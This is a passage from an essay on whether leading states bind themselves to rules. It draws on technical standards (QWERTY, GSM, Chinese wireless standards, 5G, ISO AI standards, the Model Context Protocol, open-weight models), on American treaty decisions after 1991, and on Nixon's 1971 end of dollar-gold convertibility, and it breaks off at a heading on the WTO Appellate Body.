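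David thought the industry had settled on the wrong standard. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly faster layout in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments seemed to show that it repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They described their search for the Navy report in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy study, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved their speed by 75 per cent, while eighteen who had more training on QWERTY improved by 28 per cent. But the Navy measured the two groups differently, and Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that one of these differences nearly halved the QWERTY group's measured gain. Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

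They are convincing about the Navy study, and some laboratory evidence also supports them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. However, people in a laboratory have not spent years learning to use one of the products.

This dispute is mainly about whether markets get stuck with bad standards. A leading state that wants its rules to survive cares more about how long a standard lasts, and both sides agree that QWERTY has lasted for well over a century. But if Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY may have lasted because nothing much better came along. Its survival would then be weak evidence that lock-in can protect a standard from a clearly superior rival. It also did little for Remington, since any competitor could copy the layout.

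### Power and preparation

In Arthur's model, chance determines which standard wins, but governments and companies can try to influence the choice. Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* (1991) examines cases in which everyone wants a common standard but they disagree about which one. Suppose a shared American standard is worth 10 to the United States and 6 to Europe, a shared European standard is worth the reverse, and two separate standards are worth 3 to each. Once they have agreed on a standard, neither has any reason to break away. Krasner argues that national power usually determines which standard they adopt.

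He also found that power affected whether states made rules at all. A country with satellites could photograph other countries from orbit without their help, and no international regime emerged to govern this. States did agree on how to divide the radio spectrum, because even a strong state suffers if its neighbours transmit on the same frequency. Those rules later changed as the balance of power did. This fits Gruber's argument about go-it-alone power, and it suggests that rules will be hard to get for AI systems that a leader could use without anyone else's cooperation.

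Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli put less weight on national power. They studied private bodies that write international rules, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which together produce 85 per cent of international standards for manufactured goods. Their research included surveys of more than two thousand firms and over two hundred interviews. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), they argue that a country's influence depends on whether its firms hear about a new standard early and present a common position. Europe's national and regional bodies were good at informing and coordinating firms on product standards, where European firms tended to prevail, while American institutions were good at this in financial reporting, where American interests tended to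 prevail.

Power alone doesn't explain how these disputes ended, because the United States did better in one field than in the other. The two accounts are compatible. Power affects whether other states need a common standard badly enough to compromise. Once everyone has sent the question to the same committee, preparation affects what the standard contains. A country that leads in AI could therefore still do badly in ISO if its companies turned up late or argued with one another.

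### Four cases from mobile communications

GSM began in the 1980s, when European telephone operators wanted a digital mobile system that worked across borders. In September 1987 fifteen operators from thirteen countries signed an agreement to develop it (GSMA, *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old*, 2007). Hillebrand (2007), in *Major Milestones*, records that the European Community reserved radio frequencies for it that year, that the first commercial networks were in service in 1992, and that China and Russia had networks by 1996. By 2007 GSM and its successors had 85 per cent of the world market.

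The operators had in effect coordinated a switch, which the users Arthur describes cannot do alone. Each could order equipment knowing that the others had also committed. The United States, by contrast, let its operators choose between competing systems. GSM's success outlasted the advantage it gave European companies. Nokia became the world's largest phone maker, then sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014, after Apple and Google had made a phone's software matter more to buyers than its radio.

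China tried to use its home market to establish its own wireless standard. Yan and Li (2018) recount in *Balancing Between ‘De Facto’ and ‘De Jure’ in Standard-setting Strategy* that in 2003 China ordered all wireless network equipment sold in the country to use WAPI, a Chinese security system incompatible with Wi-Fi chips. Intel refused to support it, and the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, wrote to two Chinese vice-premiers demanding that they drop the plan. China postponed the order indefinitely in April 2004. Two years later, according to InformationWeek, only 22 per cent of ISO's members supported WAPI as an international standard, while 86 per cent supported the American-backed alternative.

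American pressure probably explains the postponement better than it explains the vote. WAPI's designers had kept its encryption algorithm secret, so other countries were asked to trust a security system they could not examine. Wi-Fi also had many users already, which made WAPI much like standard C.

TD-SCDMA, a Chinese system for third-generation (3G) phones, had more success in gaining international approval. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, approved it in 2000 alongside two foreign systems. Yan and Li think the rivalry between the foreign camps helped, since each was courting China for its market. The system was much less successful commercially. China Mobile launched its network in 2009 and spent an estimated 200 billion yuan on the system, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014), but began phasing it out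 after about five years. Hardly any foreign operators had adopted it.

Yan and Li call TD-SCDMA a success, while *TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile* (2021) presents it as a failure that taught China Mobile how to do better next time. China Mobile did do better with 4G. It helped set up an international group to promote its preferred technology, and by July 2016 the group had 124 member operators, according to TeleGeography's *4G Breaks Through That Great Chinese Wall*. Formal approval of TD-SCDMA had evidently been worth little without foreign companies that wanted to use it.

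The 5G standard was a compromise between competing technologies. Companies write mobile standards in a body called 3GPP, and in 2016 they had to choose a method for correcting transmission errors. American and other Western firms mostly favoured a method called LDPC, and Huawei favoured polar codes. 3GPP used LDPC for one part of the system and polar codes for another, an outcome that a source quoted in Light Reading called "Solomon-like". Chinese companies did not always vote as a bloc. China Policy's *global 5G standards* cites a Lenovo vice-president who said that her company and many other Chinese firms had supported LDPC at earlier meetings.

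Huawei's influence has since grown. MLex (2026) reports an analysis that ranks it first in the number of 5G patents and in technical proposals to 3GPP, though the American company Qualcomm leads when the analysts weight patents by quality. The United States and several of its allies still kept Huawei equipment out of their networks. They could use a standard Huawei had helped write and buy the equipment from other companies.

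The patent rules resemble Ikenberry's bargain on a small scale. A company whose patent is essential to a mobile standard normally promises to license it to everyone on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. It gives up the chance to shut out its rivals, and in return they build its technology into their products. This promise is credible largely because courts can enforce it, which they can't do for most promises between states. In 2023, for example, a court in Chongqing set worldwide royalty rates for Nokia's patents in a dispute with the Chinese phone maker OPPO.

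### Official standards for AI

ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible for a system and how staff assess its risks. A company can be certified for following these procedures regardless of what its most powerful model can do.

European standards have more legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a company meets a legal requirement if it follows the corresponding "harmonised" standard, so the engineers who write these standards largely decide what the law means in practice. They were supposed to finish in April 2025 but fell well behind. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, partly because the standards were not ready.

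The American government has concentrated on AI agents, systems that use other software to carry out tasks with little human direction. In February 2026 CAISI, its AI testing centre, started an initiative to encourage industry-led standards for agents and strengthen the American position in international standards bodies. By then, companies had already adopted a common way to connect agents to other software. Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains, and China's World AI Cooperation Organization are political bodies and do not develop technical standards.

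### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent needs access to a calendar to book a meeting. Without a common interface, every AI application would need a separate connection to every calendar, database and email program. Ten applications and a thousand tools could need 10,000 connections. With a shared protocol, they would need 1,010 pieces of software, one for each application and tool. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to provide such an interface.

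Developers adopted MCP quickly. *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits by December 2025, and in 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation reported more than 110 million. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures are not counts of users. MCP requests are a better sign of actual use, and by August 2026 people using ChatGPT, a competitor's product, were triggering 98 times as many as in January.

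Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP in December 2025, when it transferred the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation. It had founded the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the supporters. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, including China's Ant Group (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

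The transfer resembles strategic restraint. Companies may hesitate to depend on an interface that a rival can change at will, and the foundation says neutral governance let OpenAI and Anthropic develop an extension together in January 2026. But the foundation has an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI had already begun supporting MCP in March 2025, nine months before the transfer. Anthropic also gave up little, because it makes its money from its models, and a popular protocol makes those models more useful whoever runs it. David Soria Parra, the Anthropic engineer who helped create MCP, was still its lead maintainer when the foundation took over.

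But control over revisions does matter. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* says the July 2026 version of MCP "marks a break with the standard we've known". A steward can therefore change even a widely adopted interface and expect most users to follow, as Swedish drivers did when their country switched to driving on the right. That gives the steward some power over everyone who depends on the interface. Many governments disliked American stewardship of the internet's root zone, its master list of endings such as .com, for the same reason.

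### Open-weight models

Some people hope, or fear, that freely downloadable models will become standards in the same way. If programmers in Nairobi and Jakarta learn on a Chinese model, adapt it and build products on it, later programmers may find it easiest to do the same. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese models made up about 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. In January 2026 Chinese state media reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face.

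These numbers are large, but they probably overstate the lock-in. Meta's Llama was the leading open-weight family in 2023 and 2024, and Qwen overtook it within about a year. Programmers could switch easily because much of the software they had written to run Llama could also run Qwen. The tools and file formats outlasted the model they were made for, so a country whose companies had the most popular model could lose that position at the next release.

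Open weights give other states an unusually firm guarantee that they can keep using a model. A government can order a company to cut off foreign customers, but it cannot retrieve a file they have already copied. A middle power that runs its hospitals on a downloaded model therefore keeps that model even if it is later cut off, although it may not get the next one. Because copies cannot be retrieved, it is also difficult to limit what anyone does with them.

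### Interfaces and limits on conduct

A technical interface is largely self-enforcing. If a company dropped MCP for a private protocol, its agents would lose access to thousands of tools, and the company itself would be hurt most. With a limit on conduct, each new adopter, in Arthur's terms, adds to the value of the agreement but often also to the gain from cheating. If twenty states agree not to use AI to break into one another's power grids and a twenty-first joins, all of them benefit, but a state that secretly breaks the agreement has one more unsuspecting target.

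The long life of GSM or QWERTY is weak evidence of how long a rule on military AI would last, because those standards survived when abandoning them mostly hurt whoever did so. To make a limit on conduct last as long, states would have to tie it to something the leader would not want to lose.

A shop that wants to accept payment cards has to follow the card companies' rules on protecting customers' data, and it can lose the ability to take cards if it doesn't. The stewards of agent protocols could similarly require every agent to identify itself and keep a record of its actions, and services could refuse to connect to any agent that did not. A company would then have a commercial reason to comply, even if its government disliked the rule. The European AI Act works in much the same way, by making access to a large market conditional on following its rules.

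The method works only on systems that need to connect to other people's software or reach other people's customers. The AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and an army that runs a model in its own data centre doesn't need an ISO certificate or a connection to other people's software.

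## American conduct toward institutions after 1991

Unlike most technical standards, many treaties restrict what a government does with its armed forces, and after 1991 the United States had to decide on many such treaties. The Soviet Union dissolved in December of that year, leaving no state that could match American power. From 1990 to 1998 the American economy grew by 27 per cent, Europe's by 16 per cent and Japan's by 7 per cent. By the end of the decade the United States was spending about as much on defence as the next fourteen countries together. If a large gap in power favours binding, the United States should have done a lot of it between 1991 and about 2008.

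### What the theories predicted

In *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* (2003), Ikenberry wrote that the search for agreed rules "should increase rather than decrease" as the United States became the only superpower. This extended his earlier argument about large gaps in power to a leader without a rival. He also made the testable prediction that the United States might refuse particular treaties but should not fundamentally turn away from multilateralism, the coordination of three or more states under agreed rules.

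Realists mostly expected the opposite. They thought the United States had accepted some limits during the Cold War because it needed allies against the Soviet Union, and that it now needed allies less. Kenneth Waltz, whom Ikenberry quotes, wrote that "strong states use institutions, as they interpret laws, in ways that suit them". Waltz also thought other states would eventually combine against the United States. Robert Jervis argued in 2003 that a state with nobody to check it will tend to use its power freely, whoever is in office.

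In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) agreed that little would restrain the United States from outside, but they did not expect a coalition against it. They argued that once one state's share of power passes a certain threshold, the usual external pressures largely stop constraining its security policy. Both disapproved of George W. Bush's foreign policy, and in 2003 they began a paper meant to show that other states would penalize the United States for it, but they abandoned the paper because they could not find enough evidence.

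### What the United States accepted

NATO grew after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Senate approved the admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic by 80 votes to 19 in April 1998, and they joined the following March. Seven more countries, including the three Baltic states, joined in 2004 after a Senate vote of 96 to 0. Enlargement gave the United States ten more allies but put few new limits on American forces. The nearest thing to a limit was a 1997 agreement with Russia, which was a political statement and not a treaty. In it, NATO said that it had no plans to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory and that it would not permanently station substantial combat forces there in the "current and foreseeable security environment".

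In the 1990s, the United States joined trade agreements that restricted its own conduct. Congress approved NAFTA in November 1993, by 234 to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate. NAFTA let panels drawn from the two countries in a dispute overturn some American anti-dumping duties, and let Canadian and Mexican investors bring claims against the US government. A year later, Congress approved membership of the new World Trade Organization, by 288 to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate, although the United States would no longer be able to block rulings against it. The same law let Congress vote every five years on whether to leave, and in 2000 the House voted against leaving by 363 to 56.

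### What it refused or left

In December 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines. American negotiators had asked for an exception for Korea, where mines were part of the defence against an invasion from the North. The other governments refused, and the treaty allows no reservations, so President Clinton did not sign.

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, would have required the United States to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level, while China and India had no targets. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that left developing countries without new commitments. Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and Bush rejected it in March 2001.

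Clinton also signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but in October 1999 only 48 senators voted for it and 51 voted against. It needed 67.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In Rome in July 1998, 120 states voted to create it and seven, including the United States, voted against. The US government had wanted the UN Security Council to be able to veto cases. Clinton signed the treaty on 31 December 2000, the last day for signatures, but advised against ratifying it as it stood. In May 2002 Bush's government told the UN that the United States would not join.

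The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only a small area each against missiles, so that neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it started. President George W. Bush wanted a wider missile defence, so he gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

The United States first took its case against Iraq to the Security Council, which voted 15 to 0 in November 2002 to demand new weapons inspections. The United States then sought a second resolution to support an invasion, dropped the attempt when it could not get the votes, and invaded in March 2003. President Clinton had also used force without the Council's approval, against Iraq in 1998 and Serbia in 1999.

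It is easy to read too much into these refusals. Ikenberry points out that the United States was party to about 400 multilateral treaties in 1980 and nearly 600 in 2000, and that it ratified roughly as many in the late 1990s as in earlier five-year periods. Governments were also proposing many more treaties, so a country that accepted the same proportion as before would still have refused more of them. But Ikenberry's count gives a fisheries agreement the same weight as the ABM Treaty, so although it is good evidence that the United States was still signing treaties, it reveals little about whether the country still accepted important limits.

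### Did the United States only accept rules for others?

The United States generally appears to have accepted rules on trade and refused rules on its armed forces, though some treaties are exceptions.

| Agreement | Limits on American forces | What others gave | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA | None | Access to their markets | Accepted, 1993 |
| WTO | None | Access to their markets | Accepted, 1994 |
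| START II | Fewer nuclear warheads | Russia accepted similar cuts | Senate approved, 1996 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No chemical weapons | The same ban, with inspections | Senate approved, 1997 |
| Landmine treaty | No anti-personnel mines | The same ban, but Russia and China stayed out | Refused, 1997 |
| Test-ban treaty | No nuclear tests | The same ban | Senate rejected, 1999 |
| Kyoto Protocol | None | Cuts by rich countries only | Rejected, 2001 |
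| ICC | Soldiers could face trial | The same exposure, but few had troops abroad | Refused, 2002 |
| ABM Treaty | Very limited missile defence | The same limit on Russia | Left, 2002 |

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, although the treaty allowed foreign inspectors into American plants. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same. START II, which the Senate approved by 87 to 4, would have eliminated the Russian land-based missiles that most worried American planners. In both cases the United States accepted limits on its own forces to get changes it badly wanted in other countries' forces.

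Kyoto fits the same reasoning, because the countries whose future emissions most worried senators had not promised to limit them. The ABM Treaty had also become a worse bargain for the United States, because it had restrained the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, and did not bind North Korea or Iran, whose missiles Bush talked about.

The American refusal to ratify the test ban does not fit Ikenberry's account. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, more than any other country, and had stopped in 1992. A ban would have made it harder for others to catch up, which is the kind of rule a leading state should want to lock in. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests, or that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. They may have been right, but a government that reasoned as Ikenberry describes would probably have ratified the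 treaty anyway.

The United States seems to have judged treaties one at a time by what it would get from the other signatories. Ikenberry's bargain also requires a leader to accept some unwelcome rules in return for other states' trust. That trust was most of what the United States stood to gain from the landmine treaty and the ICC, and it joined neither.

Another explanation, from Ikenberry, is that the United States was resisting a new type of rule rather than rules in general. The institutions of the 1940s came with vetoes, weighted votes and escape clauses, while some of the newer treaties did not. The missing veto at the ICC and the ban on reservations in the landmine treaty support this explanation. However, he admits that the United States had championed the WTO, which was also of the newer type.

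### A missing rival, or politics at home

The collapse of the Soviet Union explains some of this well. It made Russia's agreement on missile defence less important and allies less necessary in war. NATO's campaign against Serbia in 1999 gave other members a say in American operations, which many American officers found slow and frustrating. Two years later the United States turned down most of the military help NATO members offered for the invasion of Afghanistan.

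The timing of American refusals does not closely match the Soviet collapse. The United States joined NAFTA and the WTO after the collapse, and its main refusals began only in 1997. It had also refused rules during the Cold War, including the 1982 Law of the Sea convention. The loss of a rival may have made refusal easier, but something else must explain which treaties the government refused and when.

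Domestic politics is one possible explanation for the American turn away from institutions. Skidmore, in *The Unilateralist Temptation in American Foreign Policy*, examines sixteen cases under Clinton, Bush and Barack Obama and finds more continuity than their speeches suggest. He traces the turn to the end of the Cold War, which changed American politics as well as the balance of power abroad. The Soviet threat had helped presidents overrule domestic groups that disliked a treaty, and without that threat presidents gave way more often. *America Unbound*, in an extract published by the Center for American Progress, similarly says that Americans who favoured international institutions lost their strongest argument when the Soviet Union collapsed.

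Votes in Congress partly support this. Republicans won both houses in November 1994, and the outgoing Congress approved the WTO before they took over. Only four Republican senators voted for the test ban. But more Republicans than Democrats voted for NAFTA in the House, a Republican Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention and NATO's enlargement, and no senator opposed the resolution against a Kyoto-style treaty. Party control therefore explains the test-ban vote much better than it explains the others.

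Scholars also disagree about how much domestic politics had changed. Kupchan and Trubowitz (2007), in *Dead Center*, describe a postwar compact between the parties that combined military power with international partnership, and argue that it had broken down. Friedman (2024) disputes that there was a steady erosion, noting that Americans disagreed bitterly over Truman's invasion of North Korea. *Everything Old Is New Again* traces Republican opposition to multilateralism to the early twentieth century and finds that it mattered even at the height of the Cold War. If so, the opposition predates the Soviet collapse, though the collapse may have removed a reason for presidents and moderate Republicans to resist it.

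Voters do not seem to have demanded the refusals. In a 2002 survey that Ikenberry cites, 71 per cent of Americans wanted their country to solve international problems with other countries, and most favoured joining both Kyoto and the ICC. But few people choose candidates based on such questions, so a determined minority in the Senate could block a treaty at little electoral risk.

### Ikenberry on the liberal and imperial logics

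Ikenberry thinks the basic structure of trade rules and alliances was never under serious attack during the Bush years. He adds that the beliefs of a few senior officials matter more when no rival constrains a state, and some of Bush's officials had long distrusted treaties. He thought such officials might underestimate the harm they were doing, but doubted that voters would support a costly unilateral policy for long.

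This reply makes the theory hard to disprove, because it treats American self-binding as the pursuit of long-term interest and any refusal as a mistake by the country's leaders. The continuity Skidmore describes is also evidence against blaming Bush's officials. Clinton refused to join the landmine treaty before they took office, and Obama joined neither that treaty nor the ICC after they left.

In 2005 Ikenberry gave a more useful account, in which a leading state without rivals can rule in two ways. In the liberal one, it works through general rules that also limit itself. In the imperial one, it deals with each country separately and rewards those that cooperate. One-to-one bargaining gets more out of each partner, but the leader has to bargain again each time it wants something. George W. Bush's administration used this method against the International Criminal Court when it asked dozens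 of countries to sign separate promises not to hand over Americans to the court.

Ikenberry's evidence for the imperial logic comes from the years after 1945, when the United States joined the Europeans in NATO but made mostly separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others in East Asia. He gives two main reasons for the difference. Western Europe had several states of similar size that could form a group, and the United States wanted much more from Europe, where it hoped to unite the continent and support democratic governments against communism. In Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it had less reason to limit itself.

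This comparison fits poorly with his claim that a larger gap favours binding. Unlike the comparison of 1815, 1919 and 1945, it involves the same leader in the same years, and that leader bound itself less where its advantage was greater. The decades after 1991 look similar. The United States accepted binding rulings in trade, where the European Union was about as large and could retaliate, but refused most new limits on its military power, where its lead was greatest. What the leader needs from other states seems to predict its restraint better than the size of its lead does.

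Ikenberry later moved some way towards this view. In *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of *Liberal Leviathan*, he accepted that becoming the only superpower had "to some extent diminished" the United States' incentives to bind itself. He added that these incentives would grow again if the country saw its lead fading.

### Whether other states made the United States pay

In trade, other states could threaten to retaliate when the United States broke the rules. President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel in March 2002. The WTO ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against some $2.2 billion of American exports, including Florida citrus fruit. Bush withdrew the tariffs within a month. American companies that used steel had also been complaining, so the threat of retaliation was not the only reason, but its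 timing suggests that it mattered.

Robert Pape and Stephen Walt argued that George W. Bush's policies had damaged America's reputation for good intentions, and that other major powers had begun "soft balancing", using diplomacy, economic ties and institutions to frustrate a stronger state without confronting it militarily. Pape thought that even a small change in how others saw American intentions would matter a great deal, because nobody could stop the United States if it turned aggressive. He warned that soft balancing could grow into rival alliances and arms build-ups.

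Supporters of the idea relied mainly on four cases: Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnership with China, military cooperation within the European Union, and French, German and Russian opposition to the Iraq war. Brooks and Wohlforth ask whether each government would have acted much the same way for other reasons, such as profit, regional security problems, disagreement with a particular American policy, or votes at home.

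Those reasons explain a great deal. Russia's contract for the Iranian reactor at Bushehr was worth about $800 million to a nuclear industry that had few customers. European governments wanted forces of their own partly because they had been unable to stop the wars in Yugoslavia. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, campaigned against an Iraq war in 2002 and narrowly won re-election, but his government still let American forces use their German bases for the invasion. Brooks and Wohlforth find no sign that any major power consistently gave up other goals to hold the United States back. They also note that an ocean separates the United States from most of the states that might fear it, while those states are close to one another.

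They are probably right that this was not balancing, but a leader's conduct can lose it other states' help even when no coalition forms against it. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament fell a few votes short of letting American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, so the United States lost its planned northern front. In the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised, other countries paid about $54 billion of an estimated $61 billion cost, while in 2003 American taxpayers paid for nearly everything. Some of that difference is unrelated to the Council's authorisation, since Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had good reasons of their own to pay in 1991.

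The campaign against the ICC also hurt the United States. The Security Council exempted American peacekeepers from prosecution for a year in 2002 and renewed the exemption in 2003. In June 2004, after photographs had appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States dropped its request for another renewal because it could not find enough votes. Congress had meanwhile cut military aid to many ICC members that would not sign a separate agreement. By 2006 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was comparing the cuts to "shooting ourselves in the foot", and the government began to waive them.

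Other states did not punish American conduct on one subject by withholding cooperation on another. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, European diplomats interviewed in 2003 said the quarrel over Iraq had not affected their trade talks with the United States. About ten weeks after invading Iraq, Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, a scheme for stopping ships that carry materials for weapons of mass destruction, and France and Germany became founding members. In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, also an American proposal, which requires every state to keep such weapons from terrorists.

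Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that a state has several reputations. The United States was late with its UN contributions but paid its NATO bills, and officials at each institution knew their own experience and didn't much care about the other's. The United States could also tie one issue to another more easily than its partners could. Yemen lost its American aid three days after voting against the first Gulf War, and New Zealand missed out on a trade agreement partly because it had opposed the Iraq war and banned nuclear-armed ships from its ports.

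The two anti-proliferation schemes are weaker evidence than they seem. France and Germany also wanted to keep nuclear materials from terrorists, and neither scheme required them to trust an American promise of restraint. The schemes show that a leader that has just defied the Security Council can still persuade other states to support rules that restrict third parties. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that lost legitimacy helps explain some of the extra burdens and missed opportunities of 2001 to 2006, though they think a state as powerful as the United States can usually recover it.

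### A leader that expected to stay ahead

During this period, the United States did not expect to decline soon. Its 2002 National Security Strategy warned other countries not to try to match American military power. The period is therefore a fair test of whether a large power gap is enough to make a leading state bind itself, and it suggests that the gap is not enough. It is a much weaker test of Ikenberry's argument about foreseen decline, because the United States did not foresee any.

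The trade and alliance institutions survived, but the United States had inherited most of them. Keeping NATO was much easier than creating it would have been, so its survival is weak evidence about whether a leader without rivals would found a comparable institution.

The American lead also had limits. Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and the United States wanted the cooperation of the European Union and Japan, which had large economies. Other states could still impose serious consequences on the United States for some of its choices, which they could hardly do to a state with a decisive lead in capabilities.

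Some of the harm also came after the period ended. When the ABM Treaty lapsed in June 2002, Russia merely announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never taken effect. In March 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said Russia had developed them in response to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted the weapons anyway, but a study that stopped in 2008 would have recorded very little harm from the withdrawal.

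## How the United States left or disabled rules it had designed, from 1971 to 2026

The United States left the ABM Treaty openly and with proper notice. It has escaped other rules less formally, including several that American officials had largely designed. In 1971 President Nixon used a Sunday evening broadcast to suspend the exchange of dollars for gold, the central promise of the postwar monetary system. From 2017 American governments shut down the World Trade Organization's appeals court by blocking the appointment of judges. In 2025 and 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawals from dozens of organisations. If institutions bind a leading state tightly, exits like these should have serious consequences for it.

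### The promise to sell gold at 35 dollars

From 1946 other governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States exchanged dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, as Ohlmacher recounts in *The Dissolution of the Bretton Woods System*. Only foreign governments and central banks could make this exchange. It limited American policy because they could drain the country's gold reserves by handing back dollars they did not want. This danger was remote in 1949, when the United States had about $25 billion of gold and Europeans badly wanted dollars to buy American food and machinery.

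The economist Robert Triffin explained in 1960 why the promise would become harder to keep. World trade was growing, so other countries needed more dollars, which they could get only if the United States paid out more than it took in. But the gold stock was not growing, so each extra dollar abroad made it less likely that the United States could redeem them all. Spending on the Vietnam War and heavy American investment abroad added to the dollars held overseas. By the summer of 1971 the gold stock had fallen to about $10 billion, while foreign governments and central banks held roughly three times as much in dollars.

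Well before then, the system depended on allies not asking for gold. France asked for a great deal of it in the 1960s. But West Germany relied on American troops, and in 1967 its central bank promised in writing not to ask for any.

The United States also reasonably complained that Japan and West Germany sold far more abroad than they bought, partly because their currencies had become too cheap against the dollar, and that nothing in the rules forced them to correct this. The United States could not easily lower the dollar by itself, because other countries could lower their currencies by the same amount. It could have defended the gold price by raising interest rates and cutting spending, but unemployment was about 6 per cent, Nixon faced an election in 1972, and he opposed monetary restraint, according to the Economic History Society's *Ending Bretton Woods*.

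### August 1971 and the end of fixed rates

On 15 August 1971 Nixon announced that he had decided "to suspend temporarily" the conversion of dollars into gold (quoted in *Britain, Nixon and the End of Bretton Woods*). No president has resumed it. Nixon also froze wages and prices for 90 days and put a 10 per cent surcharge on most dutiable imports.

Nixon's treasury secretary, John Connally, used the surcharge as a bargaining tool and would not lift it until other countries raised the value of their currencies. A GATT working party called it inappropriate, but none of the large trading partners retaliated. In December the United States got most of what it wanted at a meeting of ten rich countries at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. Japan raised the yen by about 17 per cent against the dollar, and West Germany raised the mark by about 14 per cent. The United States dropped the surcharge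 and changed the official gold price to $38, though it would not sell gold at that price.

The new rates lasted little more than a year. The United States devalued again on 12 February 1973, speculators kept selling dollars, and European governments closed their currency markets on 1 March. When the markets reopened two weeks later, governments let the main currencies float.

The United States suffered little for breaking its promise. The allies stayed in NATO, and in 1978 the IMF's members amended its rules to permit the floating rates they already had. The states that had trusted the promise lost more. By the middle of 1973 an ounce of gold sold for over $100, so a central bank that had taken gold in the 1960s, as France's had, did much better than one that had kept its dollars. The broken promise also led members of the European Community to agree in 1972 to hold their currencies close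 to one another, an effort that eventually led, through the European Monetary System, to the euro.

### Why the dollar stayed central

Other countries kept using the dollar, mainly because they had no better alternative. West Germany and Japan discouraged foreigners from holding large amounts of marks and yen, since heavy foreign buying would have pushed up their exchange rates and hurt their exporters. A central bank with billions to invest needed assets it could sell quickly, and no other country had a government bond market as large as the American one. Oil exporters quoted prices in dollars, and banks in London lent in dollars. Companies that earned dollars naturally borrowed in dollars too.

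The promise to exchange dollars for gold helped persuade governments to hold dollars in the 1940s. By 1971 they held dollars mostly because everyone else did, an example of increasing returns, so the United States could withdraw the promise without driving them away. The dollar still made up about 57 per cent of the world's reported currency reserves in 2025.

Ikenberry expects lock-in to preserve both the restraints an order places on its leader and the benefits it gives the leader. After 1971, only the benefits to the United States survived. A weaker state that joins an arrangement because of a leader's promise therefore needs to ask whether it could still leave if the leader broke that promise.

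### Why the United States wanted binding trade rulings

In the 1980s American governments often complained that other countries ignored the rules. Under the GATT, three experts could rule on a trade dispute, but the ruling took effect only if every member agreed, including the country that had lost. The European Community blocked rulings on canned fruit and citrus, and later one on subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus. *Why Trump shot the Sheriffs* (Bown and Keynes, 2020) lists this blocking among the main American frustrations with the GATT. Another was that the GATT barely covered services, patents and films, in which American companies were strong.

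The United States responded by enforcing its own view of the rules. Under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, it investigated other countries' practices, decided whether they were unfair and threatened tariffs. It also pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits on their sales. At their peak in the mid-1980s, these limits covered 12 per cent of American imports.

In the agreements that created the WTO in 1995, other countries accepted rules on services and intellectual property, and in return the United States accepted a ban on most "voluntary" limits. All sides accepted binding rulings, with a right of appeal to a permanent Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case. American exporters hoped to win cases abroad, and other governments hoped that the United States would stop ruling on its own complaints.

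The main change was reverse consensus, under which a ruling took effect unless every member objected, including the winner. The loser could therefore no longer block it. If the loser still did not comply, the winner could retaliate up to an approved limit. But members kept the old rule for choosing judges, which required every member's consent, so any country could still block an appointment. A judge served four years and could serve a second term with the same consent.

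### The American case against the Appellate Body

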